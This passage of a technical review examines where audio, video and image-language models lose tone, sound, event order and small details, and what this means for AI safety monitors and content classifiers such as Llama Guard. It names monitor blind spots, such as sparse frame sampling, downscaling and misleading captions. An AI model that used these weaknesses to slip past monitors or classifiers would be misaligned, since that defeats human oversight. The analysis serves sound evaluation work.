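The scoring method makes these numbers less reliable. The researchers searched each free-text answer for keywords from a list and scored the first match. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes described sad speech as "sleepy", which fits the speech's low energy but counted as wrong. The list has no keywords for "enunciated", so "neutral" probably counted as correct for both the enunciated and the default style. A model that always answered "neutral" would then score 28.6%, twice the stated chance level of 14.3% and higher than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma.

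The probes could not recover the order of changes in pitch and loudness because they used features averaged over the whole recording. Nonlinear probes did no better, but they used the same averages and so had the same limit. The speakers were also performing each style on request, and a real threat may sound much less distinct.

### Do the answers follow the words or the voice?

The *content-leakage ratio* measures how far a model's description of tone depends on the words. Let t be the tone that the model names, x the sentence and e the speaking style. Then

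leakage ratio = NMI(t, x) / [NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e)],

where NMI is normalised mutual information. It is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. A ratio near 1 means that the answers follow the words, and a ratio near 0 means that they follow the delivery.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with sentence | 0.234 | 0.140 | 0.254 |
| NMI with style | 0.006 | 0.374 | 0.047 |
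| Leakage ratio | 97.7% | 27.2% | 84.4% |
| Leakage ratio, sentences in seven groups | 78.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |

When "Go to hell!" was spoken in seven styles, Chroma labeled the tone angry in all of them, including the laughing version. Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" for six of the seven. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified the whispered and sad versions.

The ratio is biased towards words because there are many more sentences than styles. Each sentence occurs in relatively few recordings, so even random answers would appear to share some information with the sentence. To check for this bias, Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups by their wording. The order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma's ratio fell from 84.4% to 31.8%, so whether it is labelled "content-driven" depends on whether sentences are treated individually or in groups.

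The result for Qwen2-Audio is much firmer. The normalized mutual information (NMI) between its answers and the speaking style is close to zero, so its answers barely changed with the style, regardless of which words it used to describe the tone.

### Does learning to speak preserve tone?

Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training to generate speech as well as text. Generating speech makes information about how people sound useful to a model. The two Qwen models have similar encoders, so comparing them provides some evidence for this explanation, but their projectors and backbones also differ.

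Their own results only partly fit the explanation. Chroma also generates speech, and even clones voices, yet identified the style only 22.6% of the time. Style also became harder to read as it passed through Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone, but not through Qwen2-Audio's. Qwen2.5-Omni stands out because it uses the style information, not because it preserves more of it.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, provide a further test. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words and compared three conditions: the transcript alone, the transcript with a written note about the delivery, and the audio. From these they calculated

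recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone).

If a model recognises 25% of emotions from the transcript, 85% with the note and 55% from the audio, the audio gives it half of the possible gain. The actual results were:

| | Question or statement | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
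| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | – | 59% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |

DeSTA2.5-Audio learned to reproduce text responses, not speech, and it still used emotion better than Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS. Audio Flamingo 3 did better on both emotion sets. Both models had trained on other recordings of emotional speech, which may matter more than learning to speak. (The missing value is for recordings that were in DeSTA's training data.)

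*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that removing a reconstruction objective from training lowered scores on emotion, gender, age and accent. Training to reproduce speech may well help models keep this information, but it is clearly not necessary. A proper test would train the same model with and without speech generation.

Peng and Nuchged also found that the losses can have different causes. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording, although a probe on a late layer separated questions from statements perfectly. Phi-4's weakness on emotion was in its encoder. Probe accuracy for Phi-4 on VESUS never exceeded 52%, compared with about 72% for the models with Whisper-style encoders.

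They then added an "angry" direction to Qwen2.5-Omni's activations, which raised the share of angry recordings the model recognised from 37% to 100%. But strong enough additions also pushed the model towards the wrong answer on some recordings of the opposite class. The experiment therefore shows that this signal can change the model's answer, but not that amplifying it makes the model more accurate.

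### When the voice contradicts the words

In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used synthetic speech in which the emotion in the voice contradicted the words. Four models had to name both the emotion and the sentiment of the words. When a sad voice said something positive, such as "I am fine", no model got both right more than 2% of the time. The best score was 13% for a happy voice with negative words and 44% for an angry voice with positive words.

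Human listeners identified the intended emotion only 65% of the time, so some of the voices were unclear. The models did worse, identifying it in 17% to 43% of all recordings.

Probes in this study identified emotion less accurately from the backbone's last layer than from the encoder. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy fell from about 75% to 59%, whereas Koduru and colleagues found almost no decline within the same model's backbone. The two studies used different emotions, voices and sentences, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at identifying emotion from 36% to 78% on the synthetic speech, but only from 52% to 57% on recordings from other collections.

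Conflicts between voice and words also cause errors in ordinary recordings. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) scored this mismatch in scripted sentences, television dialogue and online monologues. In all three, a greater mismatch made errors more likely whenever the models received the audio. OpenAI's GPT-audio reached 90.7% on the scripted sentences, but those sentences were written to express the emotion in words, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can recognise a threat from the voice.

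### Gunshots, alarms and crying

Models can often identify a background sound that they fail to mention. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) played everyday sounds under speech and asked five models to describe the audio. GPT-4o mentioned the background sound in 6.5% of the recordings and Qwen2-Audio in 29.3%. When given four options, Qwen2-Audio picked the right sound 60.2% of the time and Audio Flamingo 3 did so 74.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Anyone using such a model for safety monitoring should therefore ask it explicitly about alarms or screams instead of requesting a general summary.

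The same study made sounds grow louder or quieter, as a siren does when it approaches or moves away. No model described the movement unprompted in more than 16.4% of the recordings. When asked directly, Qwen2-Audio was right 57.2% of the time.

Audio models also make the opposite error and report sounds that are not there. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that Audio Flamingo 3 attended about as much to the audio when it reported a nonexistent sound as when it named a real one. For one recording, it reported a bleating goat that was not there. Silencing the moments it had attended to removed the goat from its description, but also removed the running water, which was real.

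*AudioGuard* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 scored 74.9% and GPT-Audio 72.0% on harmful sounds such as gunfire, forced entry and human distress. On its speech test, which includes cases where the harm depends on voice and content together, they scored 35.7% and 28.9%. Some errors on gunshots come from the similarity between sounds rather than a loss inside the model. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a collection of gunshot recordings, reports that fireworks, construction work and backfiring cars can sound so much like gunshots that dedicated gunshot detectors confuse them too.

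Audio models have even more trouble recognizing emotion in laughs and sighs without words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked five models which emotion such sounds express. The best model scored 22.7%, below the 32.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion.

### Does a larger backbone help?

Very little evidence exists on this question for tone of voice, and even less for gunshots, alarms or crying. The best controlled experiment covers general questions about speech, sound and music. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, connected the same frozen Whisper encoder to eight frozen backbones and trained only the projector. These are some of the results on two benchmarks, of which MMAR requires more reasoning:

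| Backbone | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4 | 47.7 |

Larger backbones did somewhat better on MMAR, but size had no consistent effect on MMAU, where two backbones of similar size differed by 10 points. Qwen3-8B scored 62.0 on MMAR when it read Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions of the recordings, compared with 53.0 when it used the audio features. This suggests that the encoder and projector limited its score, although Gemini is a much stronger model and may have done some of the interpretation itself.

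*SpeechSense* (Ma, Cui and King, 2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni to recognise eight attitudes, such as nervous, impatient and sarcastic, from tone of voice in neutral sentences. The average score across attitudes (macro-F1) rose from 53.4 with the 3-billion-parameter version to 56.8 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain was in attitudes such as sarcasm and confidence, and several others did not improve.

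Without fine-tuning, a larger model may not do better. When the words were neutral and only the voice carried emotion, Chen, Guo and colleagues measured scores of 34.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 29.3% for the newer Qwen3-Omni-30B. The models differ in much more than size, and the larger one is sparse, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

For sounds other than speech, *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading* (2025) reports a gain of almost 4 percentage points in classifying sound events when the backbone grew to billions of parameters. All of these gains are much smaller than the 34-point gap between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni in naming a speaking style, even though both have backbones of about 7 billion parameters.

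## Where do video models lose the order of events?

Video models often lose the order of events before encoding, because they take only a few frames from each video. When those frames show which of two actions came first, the newest frontier models usually identify the order correctly, but many open models do not. The open models' errors can arise in the encoder, the projector or the language backbone.

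The order of events can determine whether footage shows a crime. If two men hit each other, the one who struck first may be the attacker and the other may be defending himself. It also matters whether a guard shouted a warning before or after firing.

### What falls between the frames

If a model takes f frames per second at regular intervals, the probability that at least one frame catches an event lasting d seconds is

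P = min(1, f × d).

At one frame per second, a 0.3-second punch has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame. Suppose one man punches from 0 to 0.3 seconds and the other from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. Frames a second apart cannot show both punches. There is a 60% chance that a frame shows one of them, and the man throwing it may then look like the only attacker. At five frames per second, each punch would appear in at least one frame.

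Many systems sample far more sparsely. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) points out that 64 frames spread over a five-minute video are about five seconds apart. At that spacing, the punch has a 6% chance of appearing in a frame. *The Visual Bottleneck* (Zhang and Madikeri, 2026) reports that moderation systems on large platforms can process only 8 to 16 frames per video. Even with 16 frames from a 30-second clip, the chance of capturing the punch is 16%. By the data-processing inequality, no later step can restore a punch that fell between frames, though the backbone may guess that it happened.

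Sampling more frames helps, but only up to a point. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about brief events, most lasting a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% correctly at one frame per second, 38.3% at five and 36.6% at sixteen. People answered 84.3% of a sample correctly. No model exceeded 37.2% on screen recordings, which matters for a monitor that has to check whether an agent asked for confirmation before or after it deleted a file.

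The researchers also had people check whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer each question. At eight frames per second, the frames contained enough for at least 278 of 300 questions, yet the open models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. Most of these models' errors therefore arose after sampling.

Video models can have trouble finding the right moment. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested whether Gemini could count the bounces of a ball. Supplying three frames around each bounce raised the share of exact counts from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%, while sampling more frames at regular intervals helped only when there were few bounces. However, the number of frame groups equalled the correct answer, so the model may have counted groups instead of bounces.

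### Encoders with and without motion

A *frame-based* encoder processes each frame, or each pair of neighbouring frames, more or less separately. A *motion-aware* encoder lets patches from different moments exchange information, so a single feature can represent that a cup is falling, not just how high it is.

The backbone can still get the order of events from a frame-based encoder, because the visual tokens arrive in sequence. *Causality Matters* (2025) found that changing the order of the frames affected models more than changing the positional encodings, which mark each token's place. The paper attributes this to the backbone building up the order itself, since each token can draw only on earlier ones.

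Motion-aware encoders also differ in how much their features depend on the direction of a video. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared the features of clips with those of the same clips in reverse. A similarity of 1 means that direction makes no difference. The similarity was 0.37 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a video, and 0.85 for VideoPrism, a contrastively trained encoder.

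### Forward or backward?

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, studied whether models can tell if a clip is playing forward or backward. They tested this on 424 clips of irreversible events, on which people were right 89.2% of the time. First, they froze several encoders and trained attentive probes on about 169,000 other clips, half of them reversed:

| Encoder | Type | Probe accuracy |
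|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Frame-based | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Frame-based | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Frame-based | 50.7% |
| V-JEPA-L | Motion-aware | 85.0% |
| V-JEPA-H | Motion-aware | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before alignment with language | Motion-aware | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after alignment with language | Motion-aware | 49.5% |

The alignment was mainly contrastive training on captioned videos and images. Probes did well on the aligned encoder's middle layers and fell to chance only on layers near the end. A version with 6 billion parameters instead of 1 billion showed the same decline.

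Complete models did little better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 52.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%. InternVideo2's multimodal model scored 50.0%, even after training on the same clips as the probes. Han and colleagues contrast this score with the 81.1% from the encoder before alignment. But the multimodal model uses the aligned encoder, so the contrast does not show that the projector or backbone lost the information.

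Their next experiment is much more informative. They kept the encoder frozen, changed only the projector, and trained the projector and backbone on the same clips. One MLP version averaged neighbouring patches within each frame and kept all 16 time steps. The other averaged across time and kept more spatial detail. They also tried a Q-Former, which compresses the whole clip into a fixed number of learned queries. These are the accuracies of the complete models in percent:

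| Projector | Visual tokens | Encoder before alignment | Encoder after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 256 or 1,024 | near 50 | near 50 |
| MLP, time merged | 256 | 78.8 | 63.9 |
| MLP, time kept | 256 | 92.0 | 68.2 |
| MLP, time merged | 1,024 | 91.8 | 70.3 |
| MLP, time kept | 1,024 | 95.1 | 73.1 |

This design separates the effects of encoder, projector and backbone unusually well. Both versions of a clip contain the same frames, so recognising the objects or the setting does not help, and a model that always answers "forward" scores 50%. The probes and the complete models also trained on the same clips, so the probes had no advantage from extra training. The 13-point difference between 78.8% and 92.0% must come from how the projector treats time, because the encoder and number of tokens were the same.

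A probe on the aligned encoder did no better than chance, but a complete model using that encoder reached 73.1%. The direction was therefore still in the encoder's features, and alignment had only made it harder to read. The Q-Former result is less certain because Q-Formers learn slowly, as Lin and colleagues found with images, and this one was trained from scratch with only one pass through the clips.

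The final system combined the unaligned encoder, an MLP that kept the time steps and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone. It scored 98.1% with forward and backward clips in its training data and 50.7% without them. A suitable encoder and projector were therefore not enough without training that encouraged the model to use the direction.

The same training raised the final system's score only from 73.2% to 73.9% on questions about the order of separate actions in TVBench, another video test. A model that can detect reversed playback may still be unable to tell who struck first in a fight, because knowing that the video is playing forward doesn't reveal who started it.

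### Two studies of the same encoder

T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, seem to contradict the 50.7% for Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. They also trained probes to tell forward clips from reversed ones, at six stages of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 73.1% |
| Projector | 71.3% |
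| Backbone, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Backbone, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Backbone, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Backbone, layer 26 of 28 | 53.0% |

They conclude that the encoder captures the direction and that the backbone later overrides it with expectations about how events normally unfold.

The two studies used the same encoder but very different probes. The probe in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* computes a weighted average of the patch vectors from all frames, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If an encoder processes each frame separately, a reversed clip produces the same vectors in a different order, so the probe gives the same answer for both versions and is right exactly half the time. DINOv2 scored 50.0%, as this predicts.

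The REVEAL probe has separate weights for each time step:

score = Σ_t w_t · h_t + b,

where h_t is the average feature vector at time step t. It can learn, for example, that a cup that is fuller at the end than at the start suggests forward playback. The encoder does not need to represent any motion for this to work.

T V and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation, as they found no attention between different time steps in any of the encoder's 32 layers. The encoder combines neighbouring frames in pairs at the start, but it applies nearly identical filters to both, so it mostly averages them. The 73.1% therefore probably comes from the order in which the probe received the vectors, and the studies do not really disagree about the encoder.

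The data differ too. The REVEAL clips were 5 to 15 seconds long, and the probe was trained and tested on clips from the same collection. Running both probes on the same clips would show how much the difference in data matters.

The evidence for a loss in the backbone is weaker than it looks, because the probe read only the last visual token at each layer. The direction became hard to read from that token between layers 9 and 18, but by then the model could have moved it to the words of the question. The probe would miss this, since those words come after the visual tokens. Salazar and colleagues found such a move for questions about how objects relate.

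Better evidence that models' expectations override the order of events comes from cooking videos in which researchers rearranged steps, replaced them with unrelated footage or blacked them out. When models answered wrongly, they chose the answer that fit the usual recipe 56% to 70% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give about 33%, and the figure for people was 2.6%.

Users can also mislead models about the order of events. When a self-described expert confidently stated a false order, people rejected the claim 96.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 38.4%. The test did not include matching true claims, so some models may tend to agree with any claim. Either way, an uploader who writes "he hit me first" could influence a safety monitor that reads the caption along with the video.

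### One frame after another

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, looked for information about the order of events inside the backbones of several open models with about 7 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to find the words closest to each frame's visual tokens. In a clip of a person standing up, words related to sitting persisted after the movement began, then gradually gave way to words related to standing. The researchers conclude that the models describe one frame after another without representing the change itself, though a few examples cannot establish this.

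Zhang and colleagues also reversed the clips for questions the models had answered correctly. On questions about sequence, Qwen2.5-VL still gave its original answer 77.3% of the time, and a video-trained LLaVA-OneVision model did so 57.0% of the time. A model that keeps its answer may be ignoring the order of events, since reversing a clip should often change the right answer to a question about what happened next. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the unchanged answers as robustness.

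Finally, the researchers amplified the attention heads (parts of a layer with their own attention weights) that drew on many frames. In Qwen2.5-VL, the best choice of layers raised the score on a test of temporal understanding from 73.6% to 76.0% with 16 frames, and from 74.6% to 75.4% with 32. LLaVA-OneVision models gained at most one point. They tried six ranges of layers, so the largest gain may be partly luck, and the results give little sign that the models contain much unused information about order.

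### Frontier models, and knowing when the order is unclear

General video benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model perceives the order of events. *Video-Index* (2026) shuffled the frames in 51 of them, and models typically kept 96% of their accuracy.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, tested order directly with 579 pairs of everyday actions, such as turning on a lamp and opening a notebook. Each model received four or six frames and had to say which action came first, or answer "unclear" if the frames did not establish it. For example, if the lamp is off and the notebook closed in one frame, and both have changed in the next, either could have come first. These are some of the results in percent:

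| Model | Correct when frames show the order | Correct when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9 | 26.6 |

The three frontier models make few errors when ordering two clearly visible actions. The frames were usually seconds apart, and Claude and human reviewers had chosen them to control the evidence they contained, so the test does not show how well these models order two punches thrown within a second.

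Many open models gave an order even when the frames showed only one of the actions. Most of these models tended to put the visible action first, although it came first only 52.6% of the time. In the example of the two men, a moderation system with this bias would blame whichever man the sampled frame showed throwing a punch.

A model may also report a moment that is missing from the video. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the moment of contact, such as a kick or a throw, from some versions of 20 videos, then showed models a frame of that moment and asked whether it had appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 58% of the time and people 80%, where guessing gives 50%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few videos. A model that infers an unseen punch from a man lying on the ground could lead to a false accusation.

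### Does a larger backbone help with order?

A larger backbone helps somewhat, but not in every case. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 7.7 points when the frames showed the order. The larger model correctly answered "unclear" 14.5 points more often when the frames showed both actions but not their order, but 16.2 points less often when they showed only one action. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B raised accuracy by 18 points when the frames showed the order, a larger gain than Qwen3-VL's from the increase in size.

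For brief events, total size is a poor guide. These are the scores of the Qwen3.5 models on Moment-Video at one frame per second, sorted by the number of parameters they use for each token:

| Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35 billion | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 17.2% |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 18.6% |
| 10 billion | 122 billion | 20.6% |
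| 17 billion | 397 billion | 22.8% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 24.1% |

Except for the smallest model, scores rise steadily with the number of parameters in use, but going from 4 to 27 billion adds only 7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11 points just from receiving five frames per second instead of one.

The larger version of Qwen2.5-VL was no better than the smaller one at detecting disruptions to a video's sequence. T V and colleagues altered videos by shuffling frames, cutting out several seconds or mixing in other scenes. The model detected 2.9% of these changes with 7 billion parameters and 2.8% with 72 billion. Between the same two sizes, its detection of visible oddities such as inserted objects and colour shifts rose from 19.3% to 56.2%. A developer who tests a larger monitor only on what appears in the frames could therefore see a large improvement while the monitor still misses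 almost all tampering with their order.

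## What do these losses do to safety classifiers?

The worst failures of safety classifiers in published tests probably come from their training or their policy rather than from lost perception. Larger versions of the same classifier are usually only slightly better at judging images. These tests do not separate out harms that depend on a small detail, such as a pistol in a crowd, so they provide little evidence of how often classifiers miss them.

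### From a general model to a classifier

Developers usually build a safety classifier by fine-tuning an open multimodal model on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a fine-tuned version of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* model card. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL, and *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from InternVL2.5. The classifier typically receives a written policy and an image, sometimes with text, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also gives the rule that the image breaks.

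The classifier inherits its base model's encoder and projector, including the patch size and the number of patches per visual token. Fine-tuning can change the encoder's weights, so the encoder may learn to keep details it used to drop, but fine-tuning cannot recover pixels that resizing removed.

Developers sometimes shrink the input further to save compute. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for text, images, video and audio on top of Qwen2.5-Omni. They sampled one frame per second, up to 128 per video, and limited each frame to 50,176 pixels, the area of a 224-pixel square. At that limit, a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shrinks to about 299 by 168, and a pistol of 60 by 40 pixels shrinks to about 9 by 6. Because of the 128-frame limit, the frames from a five-minute video are 2.3 seconds apart.

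Classifiers for still images can lose the order of events entirely when applied to video. Zhu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier image classifier, on video by giving it 16 frames separately and flagging the video if it flagged any of them. Shuffling the frames cannot change the result. Flagging a video because of a single frame also increases false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless frames, and these errors are independent, this method flags 56% of harmless videos.

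### Scores by type of harm

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on six sets of images without accompanying text. Four cover pornography, weapons, violence and crime scenes. The other two are Facebook's Hateful Memes and UnsafeBench, which mixes many types of harm.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful images that the model flags):

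F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

These are some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Pornography | Weapons | Violence | Crime scenes | Hateful memes | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 71.9 | 65.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.9 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| LlavaGuard | 87.3 | 91.6 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 65.9 | 57.8 |
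| GuardReasoner-VL | 86.9 | 90.3 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.1 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 87.8 | 54.3 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision's exact score on weapons was 0.25. Unless nearly all of its flags were false alarms, it caught only about one weapon image in 800.

Scores in the sixties can also be poor. A classifier that flags every image scores 67 if half of the images are harmful, and 89 if 80% are. Because the score depends on the share of harmful images, the columns are not directly comparable.

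No model scored above 88 on hateful memes. Most models, including GPT-5.1, did even worse on UnsafeBench, although Bai and colleagues call hateful memes the hardest set for every model. A meme can combine a harmless picture and a harmless caption into an insult. A model may get it wrong because it misread the caption, lacked the cultural knowledge, or applied a different standard for hatefulness. A better encoder would only help with the misreading.

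### Did Llama Guard overlook the weapons?

A score near zero could mean that the model failed to detect the weapons, or that it recognised them but did not classify them as a violation. Meta optimised Llama Guard 3 Vision for prompts that combine text and images, and for text responses to them. AI/ML API's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision Turbo* page says that it is "not meant to be used as an image safety classifier". A photograph of a gun contains no harmful request unless the user adds one, such as by asking how to build the gun.

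Whether a visible gun is a violation depends on the policy. The detailed version of SingGuard's default policy lists making weapons, trading them illegally and using them for crime, but not showing a weapon. A model could recognise every gun and still correctly answer "safe" under these rules. The policy in *SafeVision*, by contrast, covers any image that contains a knife or a gun.

Other results for Llama Guard 3 Vision vary too much for a fixed weakness in the encoder to explain them. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it flagged 26% of 89 images containing weapons. It caught 92% of the sexual images in VisionHarm-T, one of their two larger benchmarks, but flagged nothing in the other, VisionHarm-C, which contains hundreds of explicit sexual images. The two benchmarks used different images and written policies. The model can evidently recognise nudity, so the policy or the prompt is the more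 likely cause of the failure on VisionHarm-C.

LlavaGuard's results also conflict. It scored 91.6 on weapons in the tests by Bai and colleagues, but a version with 34 billion parameters flagged none of the 89 weapon images. That same version correctly identified 79% of the VisionHarm-T images in a category that combines weapons, drugs, alcohol and tobacco. The zero result may have occurred because the model classified guns as acceptable under its own policy, or because the researchers' keyword search misread its answers.

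In a third case, the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni scored zero on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos. Zhu and colleagues had asked it whether "the human user's request" was harmful. A recording of a robbery is not a request, so the model could have recognised the robbery and still answered no.

Yu and colleagues attribute safety classifiers' weak performance on images to training data that consist mostly of text. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 85.7 on text but zero on a set of harmful images. They trained ProGuard on about 87,000 examples, divided almost equally between text, images, and images with text. ProGuard-7B scored 74.3 on the same images, compared with 70.4 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B, which starts from the same base model. The balance may have helped, but the two classifiers were also trained with different methods and different examples.

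The weapons were not especially hard to recognise. Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model without safety fine-tuning, scored 85.9 on the images where Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.3. But the two models have different encoders, so Llama Guard's encoder may not have captured the weapons.

### A probe that would settle it

The missing experiment is a probe for weapons on Llama Guard's own encoder. A researcher could train an attentive probe on the matched phone-or-pistol scenes described earlier, with the object at several sizes. The same scenes would then go to the whole classifier, once with a plain question about whether there is a weapon and once with a rule that bans any visible weapon. The results would separate the explanations:

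- If the probe fails even on large, clear pistols, the encoder is probably at fault. If it fails only on the small ones, resizing is a likely cause.
- If the probe succeeds but the model says there is no weapon, the information becomes inaccessible or goes unused after the encoder.
- If the model reports the weapon but answers "safe" despite the rule, its safety training is at fault.
- If it answers "unsafe" under the rule, the low score in *SingGuard* came from a mismatched policy.

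Fine-tuning may have left Llama Guard unable to answer plain questions. If so, the researcher could ask the original Llama 3.2 model instead, though its weights may differ from the classifier's. *SingGuard* compares only verdicts, which are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Existing benchmarks may also leave out many of the images on which perception fails. To build VisionHarm-T, Xu and colleagues collected harmful images from the web and kept only those that four multimodal models all classified as belonging to the harmful category. They would have discarded a photograph of a small pistol if any of the four models missed the pistol. A classifier can therefore score 92% on the benchmark and still miss many small weapons in ordinary uploads. Bai and colleagues also required several models to agree when they built SingGuard-Bench.

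Detail may matter even on the filtered images. When Xu and colleagues reduced the resolution to 90%, their classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.3%, which is about 40 more errors among 2,454 images. A stronger test would reduce the resolution in several steps and report the errors by type of harm.

### Larger versions of the same classifier

Several research groups have released one classifier in different sizes. The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful content, with the smaller version first:

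| Classifier | Text | Images alone | Images with text | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B and 7B | 78.5, 80.0 | 74.5, 75.6 | 76.3, 76.3 | 71.3, 69.0 | – |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 3B and 7B | 83.8, 82.0 | 76.9, 78.2 | 96.8, 97.1 | 77.7, 81.2 | 85.9, 86.0 |
| ProGuard, 3B and 7B | 88.5, 90.0 | 73.1, 74.3 | 79.4, 88.4 | – | – |
| SingGuard, 2B and 8B | 86.6, 87.4 | 90.3, 91.0 | 89.2, 90.9 | – | – |

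(For the two GuardReasoner models, the image columns are weighted averages of the five scores that Zhu and colleagues report. Each row uses its own tests, except that the two GuardReasoner models share theirs.)

In every family, the larger version was only about one point better on images alone. The biggest gain was ProGuard's 9 points on images with text, where the classifier has to work out what the two mean together. The other families gained much less on their image-and-text tests.

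The table also shows why an overall average can mislead. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 92.4 on images for GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, but most of those images came with text. On images alone it scored 78.2, which is more relevant to a platform that checks uploaded photographs.

GuardReasoner-Omni's gain on video comes almost entirely from one test that pairs videos with text, where the score rose from 84.5 to 91.4. On the same test, the larger GuardReasoner-VL model scored 6 points lower than the smaller one. On UCF-Crime's surveillance footage, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 89.6 and 89.9.

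In audio, both sizes scored nearly 100 on AdvBench, a set of instructions whose wording is explicitly harmful. On MuTox, which contains toxic speech in many languages, the score rose from 42.2 to 45.4. An average of 86 on audio is therefore not evidence that the classifier recognises a threatening tone.

Size matters more for some types of harm than for others. Bai and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL without safety fine-tuning alongside their own classifier:

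| Images | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 235B | SingGuard 2B | SingGuard 4B | SingGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 85.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Violence | 77.9 | 82.8 | 90.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Crime scenes | 51.7 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Pornography | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Hateful memes | 79.6 | 80.6 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
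| UnsafeBench | 43.1 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 78.8 |

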